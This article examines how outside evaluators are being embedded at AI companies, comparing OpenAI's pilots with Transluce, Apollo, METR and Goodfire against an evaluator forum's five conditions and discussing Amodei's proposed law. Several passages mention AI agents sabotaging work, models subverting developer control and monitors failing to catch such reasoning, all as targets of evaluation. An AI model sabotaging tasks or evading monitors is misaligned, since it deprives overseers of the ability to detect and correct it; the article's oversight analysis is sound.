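On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access to the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that evaluators such as METR would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors whom bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. His two reasons for slowing down AI development were the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing ability to build its own successors.

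Amodei also admitted in the essay to a weakness in Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "We are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Reporting standards such as STREAM can make omissions easier to spot, but only an outsider with access can find a problem that the company never mentioned.

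OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise the same day. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members are mostly evaluators, published its open letter on embedded evaluators. The letter welcomed statements by Amodei, Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. It also set five conditions for making such evaluations credible. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

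The first large test of these conditions came on 16 November, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The comparison below draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which gives the terms of one of these pilots.

| Condition | What the AI Evaluator Forum asks for | What Transluce gets |
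|---|---|---|
| Independence | Editorial control; no ownership by the company, no other significant business with it and no payment that depends on findings | Editorial control and no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the staff |
| Different viewpoints | Several expert organizations, free to report where they disagree with each other or with employees | A place among four organizations with different assignments |
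| Transparency | Publication of methods, findings and terms; redactions only for a limited time and for listed reasons; direct contact with the board | Publication of the terms; redaction of any non-public information; direct contact with a board safety committee |
| Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report | A process for escalating disputes; the published terms mention no protection from lawsuits |
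| Access | The same systems, data, tools and spaces as senior employees who do comparable work, and private conversations with staff | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, and selected tests and records, for six weeks |

### How far OpenAI's pilots go

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can at least see where the assessment was incomplete.

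The redaction rule is much broader than the one in the letter. The Forum would let a company remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove any "non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an evaluator sees inside a company. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although one of Apollo's main arguments for embedded evaluators concerns such models. The board's committee will still receive the full version.

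Apollo has more time and a larger team. Six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask for confidential evidence to be redacted, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something.

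OpenAI also restricts contact with its staff. If an employee it hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Evaluators can't request documents about a problem they don't know exists. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots and that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

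In one of the other two assignments, METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work, which would be useful to OpenAI but would fit poorly with the letter's first condition.

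OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots, since nobody forced OpenAI to start them, but considers them well short of what Altman promised. If the 2027 assessment has much the same limits, they will be harder to defend as caution on a first attempt.

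In its letter, the Forum asks for candid conversations with staff and for protection from retaliation, but that protection covers evaluators, not the employees who talk to them. An employee who isn't sure what counts as a breach of confidentiality has good reason to say nothing. An embedded evaluator could therefore have every document on the Forum's list and still miss what a worried engineer would have said in private. A rule specifying which evaluators employees may speak to, and what they may discuss, would reduce the risk for both the company and its staff.

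### Amodei's proposal for a law

A company can narrow a voluntary promise when it writes the contract. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed putting embedded evaluators into US law. The proposal's four other principles are risk assessments; testing and audits; a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development; and slower progress at the frontier.

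The November proposal goes further than Anthropic's earlier *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asked that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. A company could do that without giving an evaluator a desk in its offices. The proposal would apply to Anthropic's competitors too, so a company that allowed close inspection would not be at a disadvantage against one that refused.

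In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports two of the proposal's safeguards. The first would mostly let states set stricter rules than the federal law. Under the second, a company that complied with the law could still be liable for harm it caused through carelessness. Without the second safeguard, a company might use an evaluator's favorable report as a legal defense, which would put more pressure on evaluators to write favorable reports.

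The political prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want AI legislation, but the White House may respond coldly, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

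### What evaluators do with access

Even a legal right of access wouldn't guarantee a useful assessment. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) is about how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. Suppose an evaluator reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts of a company's internal agents and finds no sabotage. That result would still be consistent with about 300 cases per million sessions, so even excellent access could not show that sabotage never happens.

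Evaluators can turn access into evidence by testing claims that could prove false. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four: that training didn't give models a reason to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests don't bring out such behavior, that it hasn't occurred in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Readers would learn more from the claims an assessment tested than from a list of the systems the evaluator could open. Apollo adds that evaluators need enough resources and that their findings have to influence the company's decisions.

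The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) focuses more on what lawmakers ask evaluators to assess. It warns that a badly designed system could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much. The center is a member of the Evaluator Forum and doesn't oppose outside assessment. Following its advice would mean deciding which harms matter before deciding who gets access. Assessments would then probably cover harms such as discrimination, which OpenAI's pilots on alignment and safeguards don't cover.

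The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee them, and assign them to companies. Participating companies would pay fees into a common system instead of hiring an auditor directly. Evaluators would then have less reason to soften a report to be invited back, and new evaluators wouldn't need a personal connection to a laboratory to find work.

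The federation chose this design partly because it believes recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, making it harder for them to test models themselves. But the same political pressure could affect a clearinghouse that decides which auditors to accredit. The fees would also be optional, so unless a law or large customers made participation necessary, the companies with the most to hide could stay out and keep choosing their own evaluators.
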